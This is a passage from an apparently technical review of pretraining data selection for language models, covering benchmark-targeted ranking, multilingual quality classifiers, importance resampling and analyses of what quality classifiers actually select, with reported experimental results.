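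Much of the text the scorer rated low was plainly damaged, with wrong character encodings, scanning errors, long runs of blank space or tables of numbers. Text in capitals and in languages other than English, which are rare in the Pile, also scored low. These results fit the view that filters mainly remove bad text, since the gains were largest on the least cleaned corpora and nearly vanished on C4, which hand-written rules had already cleaned.

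Calian and colleagues did not train their scorer on any benchmark, so they cannot have fitted it to the benchmarks. But a scorer that targets the average of a corpus will not correct the corpus's mixture. If only a thousandth of the corpus is mathematics, so is about a thousandth of the target. Training one scorer took 58.4% as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model, which is worthwhile only if developers use the filtered corpus for larger or repeated runs.

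### BETR: aiming at benchmarks openly

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes the opposite course. It argues that every selection method has a target, since researchers adjust their filters until benchmark scores rise. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), makes the target explicit:

1. Take a random sample of 10 million pages, less than 0.1% of the pool.
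2. Turn each page and each benchmark example into an embedding.
3. Have each of more than 14,000 benchmark examples rank all the sampled pages by similarity.
4. Give each page the best rank it received from any example.
5. Label the top 10% of pages as good, and train a fastText classifier to recognise them.
6. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the top 10% of the tokens.

Taking each page's best rank favors pages very close to one benchmark example over pages fairly close to many. To reach the top 10%, a page had to be among the roughly 200 pages closest to at least one example.

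BETR seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues' finding that similarity to the target tasks did not help, but either of two differences might explain the results. First, the earlier methods, DSIR and GPT-3's type of classifier, compare a page's words with those of the target set as a whole, while BETR compares the page's embedding, which reflects meaning, with that of one example at a time. Second, BETR selected from 24 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as C4 has, so it had far more pages that closely matched a given question.

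The researchers trained over 500 models, with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations each, and fitted curves to their scores on ten standard benchmarks. To reach the same accuracy as a model trained on BETR's selection, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute, and one trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. BETR's selection gave better results on nine of the ten benchmarks. Papers on filtering rarely test this many sizes, and doing so makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on one lucky training run.

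The objection about fitting the test is strongest here, because the filter learns from the benchmarks themselves. To reduce this risk, the researchers selected pages using only the benchmarks' training examples, and removed pages that shared long word sequences with the test questions. LAMBADA has no training set, so they used a third of its test questions for selection and tested on the rest. Even the highest-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, so the selection did not consist of copied questions.

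Even with copies removed, the models may have learned only the skills these tests reward. To check, the researchers built a second filter from 39 other benchmarks and tested it on the original ten, where it still matched or beat the existing filters. This is the best evidence in any of these papers that selecting for benchmarks can produce general gains. But the 39 benchmarks come from Li and colleagues' test suite and are mostly the same sort of short question-and-answer tests as the ten. The experiment therefore shows that gains carry over from one set of such tests to another, but provides much less evidence about writing, conversation or long programs.

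The researchers also found that models whose training text matched the ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten but lost broader abilities, while matching the 39 varied benchmarks produced more rounded models. This is consistent with what Engstrom and colleagues saw when LAMBADA was their only target.

The argument that all filters have targets applies to earlier work. Developers kept FineWeb's rules and DCLM's reference set because they raised benchmark scores. But this shows only that other filters share the problem of fitting to benchmarks. A developer who picks a reference set by hand makes a few dozen choices based on benchmark scores, while BETR's classifier learns from a million pages labelled using benchmark questions, so it has many more ways to fit those questions.

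### BETR in a working corpus

In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) used BETR as the last step of a pipeline from raw HTML to training text. They compared BETR with three other classifiers by training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens selected by each classifier and averaging the models' scores on nine benchmarks.

| Classifier | Average score |
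|---|---|
| BETR | 53.8 |
| fastText with OpenHermes and ELI5 | 51.4 |
| BERT trained on a Llama model's ratings | 51.3 |
| DeBERTa, another neural text classifier | 49.5 |

BETR's lead of 2.4 points is smaller than the 3.5 to 4.2 points the team gained by extracting text from HTML instead of starting from WET files. Six of the nine benchmarks are also in BETR's set of ten, so the comparison favours BETR if the classifier was built from that set. The team made sure that the worked examples in the test prompts did not overlap with the examples used to build the classifier.

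Models of this size trained on the finished corpus scored on average 4.0% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on DCLM. The gain was 2.4% on knowledge and reasoning, where all three benchmarks are among BETR's ten, and 4.2% on common sense, where only one of four is. If the corpus had merely fitted BETR's benchmarks, the first gain should have been larger than the second. However, the largest gain, 6.2%, was on language understanding, where both benchmarks are among the ten. The two corpora also differ in extraction, rules and deduplication, so these figures do not isolate the classifier's contribution.

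## 2025–2026: quality classifiers beyond English

The classifiers that did best in these tests select English pages, and developers cannot simply run them on Turkish or Thai. A fastText classifier trained on English has not learned useful vectors for Turkish words. The reference set that performed best in Li and colleagues' comparison, which combined GPT-4's answers with posts from an English-language Reddit forum, has no ready counterpart in most languages.

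Strict filtering also requires a large surplus of text. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 200 billion tokens each in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. Keeping 10% of a corpus for such a run, without repeating any text, requires 2 trillion tokens to filter, which few languages have. Arabic is the sixth most spoken language, but according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* it appears on only about 0.6% of the pages in the first two Common Crawl snapshots of 2025.

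Language labels are less reliable for small languages. Suppose a small language has 10,000 pages in the crawl, a closely related large language has 100 million, and the language classifier labels one in a thousand of the large language's pages as the small language. The small language's corpus then gains 100,000 wrong pages, and only one page in eleven is in the small language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that mislabeled pages sometimes make up more than 90% of a small language's corpus.

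Good non-English benchmarks are scarce too. Many existing ones are machine translations from English, some with English words left in. Penedo and colleagues looked for tests in nine languages on which scores rise steadily during training, exceed chance early, fluctuate little and rank datasets consistently. Only 84 of 197 candidates met these criteria.

Most of the work below starts from FineWeb2, which uses no quality classifier. FineWeb2 takes the 60% of extracted pages that FineWeb had set aside as not English and filters them with FineWeb's rules, adapted automatically to each language. In one group of rules, each limit is the value that would remove a tenth of the language's Wikipedia. FineWeb2 deduplicates all 96 snapshots together, which had harmed FineWeb, but then repeats some pages up to ten times, depending on how often the rules had rejected pages with the same number of copies.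 The result is 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Models trained on it beat models trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages.

### FineWeb2-HQ

FineWeb2-HQ adds classifiers for 20 languages. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) needed good examples in many languages, so they combined professional translations of MMLU, exam questions in 44 languages, chatbot conversations, and questions and answers written by people in 65 languages. A larger version of this reference set adds automatically generated prompts and answers in 101 languages. For each language, they trained a separate classifier on up to 80,000 of these examples and an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages.

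One study compared three ways of scoring a page. The first used fastText. The other two used XLM-R, Facebook's multilingual model, to embed the first 512 tokens of the page. One of these scored the embedding with a small neural network, and the other scored it by its similarity to the nearest of 8,192 reference examples.

Messmer and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 70 and 119 billion tokens in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. They kept 10% of the pages in the first three languages, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, to leave about 70 billion tokens. The neural network with the larger reference set had the best average rank over all tests, 4.35, compared with 7.17 for fastText, 8.72 for no filter, and 8.79 for the similarity method with the same reference set. Gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the filter removed less.

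In Chinese, German and French, filtered models matched the unfiltered models' final benchmark scores after training on about 20 billion of the 119 billion tokens. The study's best figure, a match after 15% of the tokens, is for MMLU. That score was easy to match, at least in French, where the unfiltered model scored 27.1%, barely above chance. On more informative French tests, filtering raised HellaSwag scores from 51.8 to 53.8 and ARC scores from 28.5 to 31.8, but lowered scores on Mintaka, a trivia test, from 7.1 to 4.4.

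MMLU was in both the reference set and the tests, so the classifiers might have favoured pages with questions copied from it. To check, the researchers removed every page that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark and trained again. The average rank of the filtered French model did not change. The filtered English model's MMLU score fell from 34.0 to 32.2, still above the 30.5 of the unfiltered model after the same removal, and its score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 8.2 to 3.8. Copied text therefore explains part, but not most, of the English gain.

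The choice of training examples for the classifier mattered, as it had in English. In shorter runs, filtering with a classifier trained only on the 44-language exam questions produced worse models than not filtering. The classifier's German examples were mostly questions from driving-licence tests.

Messmer and colleagues also trained one model on all five languages, with 119 billion tokens of each. Multilingual models often do worse in each language than single-language models, and this happened with unfiltered text. With filtered text, the five-language model did better than the single-language models in every language except Chinese. They published filtered corpora for all 20 languages, 15 of which they had not tested by training a model.

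### One classifier for many languages

Training a separate classifier for each language requires reference text in each language. Multilingual embeddings avoid this need by representing a sentence and its translation as similar vectors, so a classifier trained on embeddings of English pages can also score French pages.

Seto and colleagues tested a quality classifier on French web text, with the same reference set as DCLM's classifier. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and averaged their scores on six tests. Keeping the classifier's top 10% raised the average from 48.4 to 50.4 for RedPajama's French text and from 51.6 to 54.2 for FineWeb2's. FineWeb2 without the classifier beat RedPajama with it, so FineWeb2's better extraction and rules raised the average more than the classifier did.

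Their results also show that translated benchmarks can mislead. The French training data for one of their French–English models was a machine translation of FineWeb-Edu. On the six tests, which are also translations, this model scored 54.2, compared with 53.7 for a model trained on unfiltered French web pages. On a test of regional knowledge, it scored 29.6 and the other model scored 31.5.

In two 2026 studies, the group at the Swiss university EPFL that made FineWeb2-HQ trained a single classifier for about 100 languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (April 2026), Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues trained the classifier on pooled reference text from all the languages and compared it with FineWeb2-HQ's single-language classifiers. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy.

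| Language | Share of pages kept | No classifier | Single-language classifier | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 40.24 | 41.90 | 42.36 |
| Spanish | 10% | 36.35 | 37.53 | 38.55 |
| French | 10% | 39.54 | 40.89 | 40.64 |
| French | 15% | – | – | 42.09 |
| Arabic | 56% | – | 37.08 | 37.58 |

At the same retention rate, the pooled classifier outperformed the single-language classifiers in Chinese, Spanish and Arabic but did worse in French. The reported 1.2-point French gain compares the pooled classifier at 15% retention with the single-language one at 10%, so it may come from the looser cut alone. Changing only the random seed of a classifier's training sample changed the results by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic, so only the Spanish gain is clearly larger than this noise. The pooled classifier also had a larger and more varied reference set, so the comparison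 does not isolate the effect of pooling.

In Arabic, keeping 10% of the pages and repeating them ten times gave a score of 37.00 with the pooled classifier, lower than the looser cut.

Turki and colleagues also filtered French pages with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. The model trained on those pages scored 41.51, slightly above the one trained on pages chosen by the French classifier. A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives of French, but not French, led to a score of 40.59. Turki and colleagues suggest that this classifier learned grammatical habits that French does not share. The difference may instead come from the reference text, since the Nordic classifier used the same kinds as the French one, while the Spanish–Italian one used the enlarged set. The gaps are also within the noise for French. Turki and colleagues concede that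 the classifiers may recognise the format of chatbot data, which looks alike in every language, as much as good writing.

In another experiment, they replaced the random web pages used as negative examples, which are mostly easy to reject, with pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Those pages tend to be fluent but uninformative. The change raised the French average by 0.8 points for both the single-language and pooled classifiers, and the Spanish average by 0.3 points for the pooled one.

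The October study, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, needed no reference text in other languages at all:

1. Take a random 0.1% of FineWeb2's text in its 100 largest languages, about 5 million pages.
2. Translate the pages into English with an open language model, keeping their style and even their mistakes.
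3. Score the translations with FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier.
4. Train a small neural network to predict that score from an embedding of the original page.

The translation took about 750 H100-hours. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. For the larger models, they started from partly trained ones and used the filtered text only for the last 50 billion tokens (3 billion parameters) or 63 billion tokens (8 billion parameters). Each classifier kept 10% of the pages. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

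| Data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2, no classifier | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| Single-language classifiers | 40.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Pooled classifier from April | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier, adapted | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| DCLM's classifier, adapted | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

No method clearly won. The adapted classifiers and the April classifier scored within half a point of each other at every model size, and switching the embedding model alone moved one result by 0.6 points. The advantage over unfiltered text shrank from almost three points to half a point as model size grew, but this is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the 8-billion-parameter model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the filtered text was added.

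The researchers also checked whether an English standard of quality pushes out local knowledge. On a test of cultural knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.6 with FineWeb-Edu's adapted classifier and 61.4 with the April classifier. They scored 59.3 with a version of the classifier trained only on English pages, so including other languages in the classifier's training probably helps.

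### German and Arabic

Teams that work on one language can tune a filter more closely. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe ELMOD, a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, in *From Data to Device*. They followed FineWeb-Edu's procedure with a German version of its prompt and had a Mistral model grade 1.4 million pages. They tested cut-offs by training a model on 20 billion tokens at each one.

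| Lowest score kept | Share of words kept | Result on German tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rules only) | 100% | better than pages the rules had rejected |
| 1 | 48% | no better than rules only |
| 2 | 17% | clearly better |
| 3 | 4% | no better than a cut-off of 2 |

Pages that score 3 are also in the sets for cut-offs of 1 and 2, so the experiment cannot isolate the value of pages that score exactly 1. Gold and colleagues chose a cut-off of 2, one point lower than FineWeb-Edu's. Their full run used 4 trillion tokens, 40% of them German, and would have exhausted the set for a cut-off of 3 much sooner.

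For Arabic, the Tahakom team first checked its classifiers against 100 pages that annotators had labelled good or bad. Half the pages came from Common Crawl's ready-made WET text and half from text extracted with trafilatura. A fastText classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference found none of the good WET pages, but it still agreed with the annotators on 94% of the WET pages because almost all of them were bad. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad pages, its accuracy was 54%, close to guessing. A classifier that added FineWeb2's Arabic text to the reference set reached 90%.

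The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens of text selected by this better fastText classifier and by an Arabic version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Average accuracy rose from 34.03 to 34.29 with the fastText classifier and to 34.70 with the educational one. Repeated runs on the final corpus varied by about 0.35, so the first gain could be chance and the second is probably real. The team did not train a model on text selected by the classifiers that disagreed with the annotators, so it remains unclear whether agreement with people predicts a better model. Li and colleagues had found that it did not in English.

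### Languages with little text

In Chinese, Spanish, German and French, models trained on classifier-filtered text beat models trained on text filtered only by rules, usually by one to three points at small scale. For smaller languages, the evidence comes from checking classifier scores rather than training models. Sabolčec and colleagues, who had too few benchmarks outside the 20 largest languages in FineWeb2, found that their classifier scored machine-written encyclopaedia articles above ordinary web pages in all eight languages they checked, including Basque, which is unrelated to any other language. For languages beyond the top 100, its scores correlated positively with the ratings of three large language models in all but two cases. This suggests that FineWeb-Edu's standard carries over to these languages. However, no one has tested whether training on the selected pages helps, and the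 three models may read these languages poorly.

Most languages have very little text to filter. Only 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations have at least 10,000 pages, and in 70% of all combinations, more than half the pages come from sites devoted to the Bible or Wikipedia. Armenian has more text, with 2.3 billion tokens, but keeping 10% would leave only 230 million. A 1-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would have to repeat them almost 90 times.

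Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, built a corpus of 4.37 million Armenian news articles from a 15-year crawl of news sites. They used no quality classifier, arguing that classifiers mainly target clutter that their source lacks. In tests with 410-million-parameter models, combining the news corpus with CulturaX, a filtered web corpus, gave an average loss of 0.532 bits per byte, compared with 0.545 for CulturaX alone and 0.561 for news alone. The combination also had the lowest loss on the test texts that overlapped with none of the training data.

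Checking for overlap with the evaluation data was necessary because 17.4% of FineWeb2's Armenian pages shared a 13-word sequence with one of the team's ten evaluation sets. Most of the matches were with Wikipedia or FineWeb2's test portion, and almost none were with the hand-written benchmarks. Loss measured on overlapping text makes a crawled corpus look better than it is.

The team then continued training Google's Gemma 4 on Armenian. When news was the only Armenian text in the training mix, the model's score on Belebele, a reading test, fell from 61.9 to 55.0. Replacing six percentage points of the mix with translated mathematics and science problems raised it to 71.6. A classifier could not have selected these problems from the Armenian web, since the team knew of no Armenian collection of worked solutions large enough to train on.

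## 2025–2026: what quality classifiers select and why it helps

Turki and colleagues suspected that their classifier had learned the format of chatbot data. Such a classifier can still select pages that improve a model. The fixed-recipe tests measured the improvement but did not identify its cause. Several groups have since examined the selected pages to find out what a high score means and why training on high-scoring pages helps.

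### The ratio behind the score

An ideal classifier scores a page by r/(r + c), where r and c are the shares of such pages in the reference set and in the crawl. The formula comes from making the average error as small as possible. With piles of equal size, a classifier that gives pages of this kind the score s makes an error on them proportional to

−r ln s − c ln(1 − s).

The error is smallest where its slope, −r/s + c/(1 − s), is zero. Solving for s gives

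s = r / (r + c) = t / (t + 1), where t = r/c.

The score depends only on t, the likelihood ratio, and rises with it, so an ideal classifier ranks pages by t. This ratio is high for pages that are much more common in the reference set than in the crawl. Using piles of different sizes changes the scores but not the ranking. With ten crawl pages for every reference page, a page with t = 10 scores 0.5 instead of 0.91, but it still ranks above a page with t = 5.

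Ranking pages by this ratio can select a very different set than ranking them by how common they are in the reference set. In the invented example below, a developer wants 500 pages from a pool of 10,000. The last three columns show what each of three selection rules would keep.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Pages in pool | Ratio t | Commonest in reference set | Highest ratio | Resampling |
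|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 50% | 2,000 | 2.5 | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| How-to guides | 25% | 800 | 3.1 | 0 | 300 | 125 |
| Science explanations | 20% | 200 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Shop pages | 5% | 7,000 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A classifier with a cut-off keeps the kinds of pages that are most overrepresented in the reference set relative to the crawl. It keeps no news, although half the reference set is news, because news is also common in the crawl.

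Importance resampling, the rule in the last column, uses the same ratio to select pages at random. Each page's chance of selection is 0.05 × t, or 50% for a science explanation and 12.5% for a news report. The selected pages then have the same mix of page types as the reference set.

### Importance resampling in practice

DSIR, which Engstrom and colleagues found slightly worse than random selection on C4, works this way. The method, from *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), counts words and word pairs in 10,000 slots, much as GPT-3's classifier counted single words, once for the reference set and once for the pool. It estimates r and c for each page by multiplying the frequencies of the page's slots in each set, then draws pages with probability proportional to r/c.

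They illustrate the difference between resampling and a cut-off with a biased coin. The pool consists of flips from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the aim is to pick ten flips that look like those of a fair coin. Tails get nine times the weight of heads, so a cut-off that keeps the ten highest weights gives ten tails. Resampling gave 44% heads on average from a pool of 100 flips and 50% from a pool of 500.

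In their main test on general text, they selected passages from the Pile, with Wikipedia and books as the reference, and trained BERT-style models on each selection. The average scores on GLUE, the collection of language-understanding tasks, were:

- Random selection: 80.25
- GPT-3's type of classifier with its random keep rule: 79.85
- The same classifier, top-scoring passages only: 81.47
- DSIR's weights, highest-weighted passages only: 81.38
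- DSIR with resampling: 82.30

Almost all of resampling's lead over taking the highest weights came from two of the eight tasks, on which repeated runs also varied most.

In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) resample web text by meaning instead of by words. Their method, CRISP, groups the passages of RedPajama's web corpus into about 260,000 clusters by embedding, counts how often each cluster occurs in a small target set, and draws web text at those frequencies. They used it to train 1.3-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, with benchmark training questions as the target set.

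Targeting ARC raised accuracy on its easier questions from 58.4% to 71.3%, but lowered MMLU from 30.1% to 28.9%. Targeting a set of mathematics and programming problems cut the ARC score to 42.4%. On the targeted tests, CRISP did better than a classifier that kept 2.5% of the pool. Matching a target closely therefore works well when the target is the task itself, though it can hurt performance on other tasks. The same conclusion does not apply when the target is only a stand-in for "good text".

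### Higher benchmark scores, worse fit to the reference set

In an ICML 2026 paper, Nait Saada and colleagues, an Apple team that includes two of CRISP's creators, tested the common belief that classifiers help by finding text like the reference set. They built classifiers with five reference sets: OpenOrca (answers written by GPT models), KnowledgePile (web text rich in specialist knowledge), OpenHermes combined with ELI5, a collection of mathematical web pages, and ARC's easier questions. For each classifier, they trained 350-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens of the highest-scoring RedPajama pages, varying the score cutoff. Every cutoff left enough text to train without repeating any.

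Tighter cuts generally raised accuracy on ARC's easier questions. The exception was the mathematical reference set, where accuracy dipped at the tightest cuts, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. If the classifiers worked by imitation, the models' loss on the reference set should also have fallen as the cuts tightened. It fell steadily only when the reference set was ARC. For the other four, the loss fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the tightest cuts predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

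For example, 70% of the pages in the invented pool above are shop pages, which are rare in the reference set. Keeping the top 30% removes the shop pages and leaves 67% news, 27% guides and 7% explanations, a mix much closer to the reference set. Keeping only the top 5% also removes the news, so a model trained on that selection will be bad at predicting half of the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues call this implicit filtering of the reference set. They sorted KnowledgePile's pages by classifier score into ten equal groups. As the web text was filtered more strictly, the models' loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. The top group was also closest to ARC in embedding space. Further training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top group raised its ARC score, but the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not. So the classifier discards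 the part of the reference set that resembles ordinary web text, which seems to have been the least useful part for these tests.

The team sometimes describes this as giving more weight to reference pages that are far from the crawl, which their formula supports only up to a point. Above the cut-off, the selection is an ordinary sample of the crawl, so it over-represents pages in proportion to 1/t. In the example, guides grow from 25% of the reference set to 60% of the selection, a factor of 2.4. Explanations grow only by a factor of 2, although their ratio is three times as high.

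CRISP gave a lower loss than classifiers on the reference set, as it is designed to. It also gave better ARC scores when ARC was the reference. With OpenOrca as the reference, classifiers gave better scores, which fits the idea that part of OpenOrca is not worth copying.

Another experiment tested whether a developer with unlimited reference text should simply train on it. The team used a classifier based on OpenOrca to pick the top 20% of the crawl and treated this large selection as a new reference set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise that set and kept the top 1% by the new score. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set itself.

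This evidence is weaker than it looks because the new reference set was filtered web text, not textbooks or expert answers, and the comparison is between a 1% cut and a 20% cut. Training a model on the first classifier's own top 1% would show whether the second round helped.

The ratio cannot explain the gain either. If the second classifier's negative examples came from the whole crawl, every page in the new reference set is five times as common in that set as in the crawl, and an ideal classifier would give them all the same score, 5/6. The second classifier could pick a best 1% only because it was not ideal. A logistic regression gives higher scores to pages farther on the positive side of its boundary, which are probably much the same pages the first classifier scored highest.

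The paper recommends filtering mainly as a way to remove bad pages in bulk. But accuracy generally kept rising as the filter became stricter, whereas removing noise should stop helping once the noise is gone. This result fits better with another of the paper's conclusions, that classifiers make the training text more like common benchmarks. No reference set was best on every benchmark. OpenHermes with ELI5 was a good all-round choice, as Li and colleagues had found, while KnowledgePile worked better for tests of knowledge such as ARC.

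Most of these results come from models of 350 million parameters, and a filter's effect can change with model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The FineWeb-Edu model was 5.0 points more accurate at 240 million parameters but 4.4 points less accurate at 1 billion.

### Data-conditioning

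Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a definition of quality that does not depend on benchmarks. Dataset A is better "data-conditioned" than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text at least as well as a model trained on the same number of tokens from B.

With perfect training, no model could have a lower loss on B than one trained on B itself. But real training is limited. Suppose half of B's pages have their words in random order. A model can learn little from those pages beyond how common each word is, so training on them wastes much of the run. A model trained on cleaner text may learn the language faster and reach a lower loss even on B.

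To check that the definition matches intuition, the team made versions of RedPajama in which each page had a fixed probability of having its tokens shuffled. Training on a version with less shuffling usually lowered the loss on versions with more. The exception was entirely unshuffled text, which has no shuffled pages for a model to learn from. The team repeated the test with models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fitted scaling curves to the results. The pattern changed little with model size but held for a narrower range of versions in longer training runs.

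Classifier scores did not produce such an order. The team used its OpenOrca classifier to divide RedPajama into bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on the middling bands predicted the text of the bottom 30% better than a model trained on that text, as the definition requires. But they also predicted the text of the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5%. The team suggests that the middling bands may be more varied.

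The result is evidence against treating the score as a measure of how clean a page is. We can't infer much from it about whether a classifier is useful, because any filter that changes the mix of subjects will tend to fail this test. A model trained on science pages predicts shop pages badly, even if both are well written. FineWeb-Edu, for example, made models much worse at predicting tweets but better at answering exam questions.

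### Length and style

Classifiers can also pick up features unrelated to a page's content. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. This preference persisted when they selected OpenOrca texts by length, and disappeared only when they chose crawl pages of matching length as the negative examples. When Li and colleagues built DCLM's classifiers, they likewise warned that some content left in the training examples could make fastText rely on "spurious" features instead of a page's main text.

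*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, published in May 2026, tests whether quality classifiers prefer Wikipedia's style. The researchers had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in that style, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers of the same design, which were trained on ratings from other language models.

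| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that newly pass a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

These shares are large compared with the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that FineWeb-Edu normally keeps. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average rise, but it still passed about 1% of the rewritten pages even at a cut-off of 4.

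One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The customer calls it one of the most perfect cups they have had and explains how they fished the chocolate chips out of the filter. The rewritten version reports the same facts in the third person under a heading about the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". Rewriting raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score. The score of a lesson plan on binary code, which was already educational, barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15.

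The rewriting put rambling pages in order as well as changing their style. FineWeb-Edu's prompt explicitly rewards coherence, so the filter's makers wanted some increase. But a tidier review of a cup of tea is still of no use in a classroom. The study trained no language model, so it does not show that the newly passing pages would make worse training text. It also raises the concern of deliberate abuse, since anyone who wants a page to end up in a training corpus can rewrite it to suit the filter.

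Part of the problem seems to come from the language models that rate these classifiers' training pages. Three master's students rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's on a scale of 0 to 5. But the researchers drew these pages from the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Subjects and formats

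The subjects a classifier favours are easier to identify than the styles it favours. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, finance, law and entertainment. The choice of reference pages also affects which subjects a classifier favours. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat websites whose owners describe themselves, found that classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites. It suggests that such filters may select for subject more than for quality. It also found, unexpectedly, that nearly all the filters preferred individuals' websites to those of organisations, even on the same subject.

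In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a classifier's benefit comes from these preferences. They sorted 200 billion tokens of rule-filtered web text into 24 subjects and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. Llama 3.1 405B labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers learned to label the rest. FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the mix of subjects more than DCLM's did. DCLM's favoured a larger number of formats and kept far more pages on entertainment and games.

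They then imitated each classifier without using its scores. They calculated what share of its selection fell into each subject and format, then picked random pages in the same proportions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection of 29 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks and perplexity (lower is better) on held-out web text.

| Selection | Accuracy | Perplexity |
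|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| DCLM's classifier | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8 | 12.5 |

The mix of topics and formats alone gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore helps mostly by changing that mix, while DCLM's helps mostly by telling better pages from worse ones of the same kind. FineWeb-Edu's choice of particular pages added 0.4 points of accuracy, which could be chance, and raised perplexity by 1.8.

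The best mix of training data also depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues estimate that much more science and academic writing would help on MMLU, while tutorials and pages about hobbies, fashion and beauty would help on HellaSwag. Developers can set such a mix on purpose, with or without a classifier.

### Sharing words with the test

An even simpler property than subject predicts which corpus does best on a benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare only how often each word occurs. Their measure is

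cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is its share of the training corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark used only the words "heat" and "water", equally often. A corpus in which each makes up 1 word in 1,024 would score 10 bits, and one in which each makes up 1 in 4,096 would score 12. A lower figure means a closer match.

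Models of 3.4 billion parameters were trained on 60 billion tokens each of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks in the main comparison, the corpora ranked in the same order by how well their vocabulary matched the benchmark as by accuracy. FineWeb-Edu was ahead on science questions, and C4 was ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA, where its vocabulary matched better. C4 is an old corpus, and its surprising strength on common sense may come partly from how often it uses everyday words.

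To test whether the match matters, they selected the 20% of pages that most improved the match for seven benchmarks, and trained models on 70 billion tokens of the selection with three random seeds. On pages from FineWeb-Edu, models with 3.3 billion parameters averaged 64.6% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for a random selection. On four other benchmarks, the difference was 0.8 points. With DCLM's pages and smaller models, each reduction in the share of pages kept improved the match and raised scores on the seven benchmarks, while the average on the other four showed no trend.

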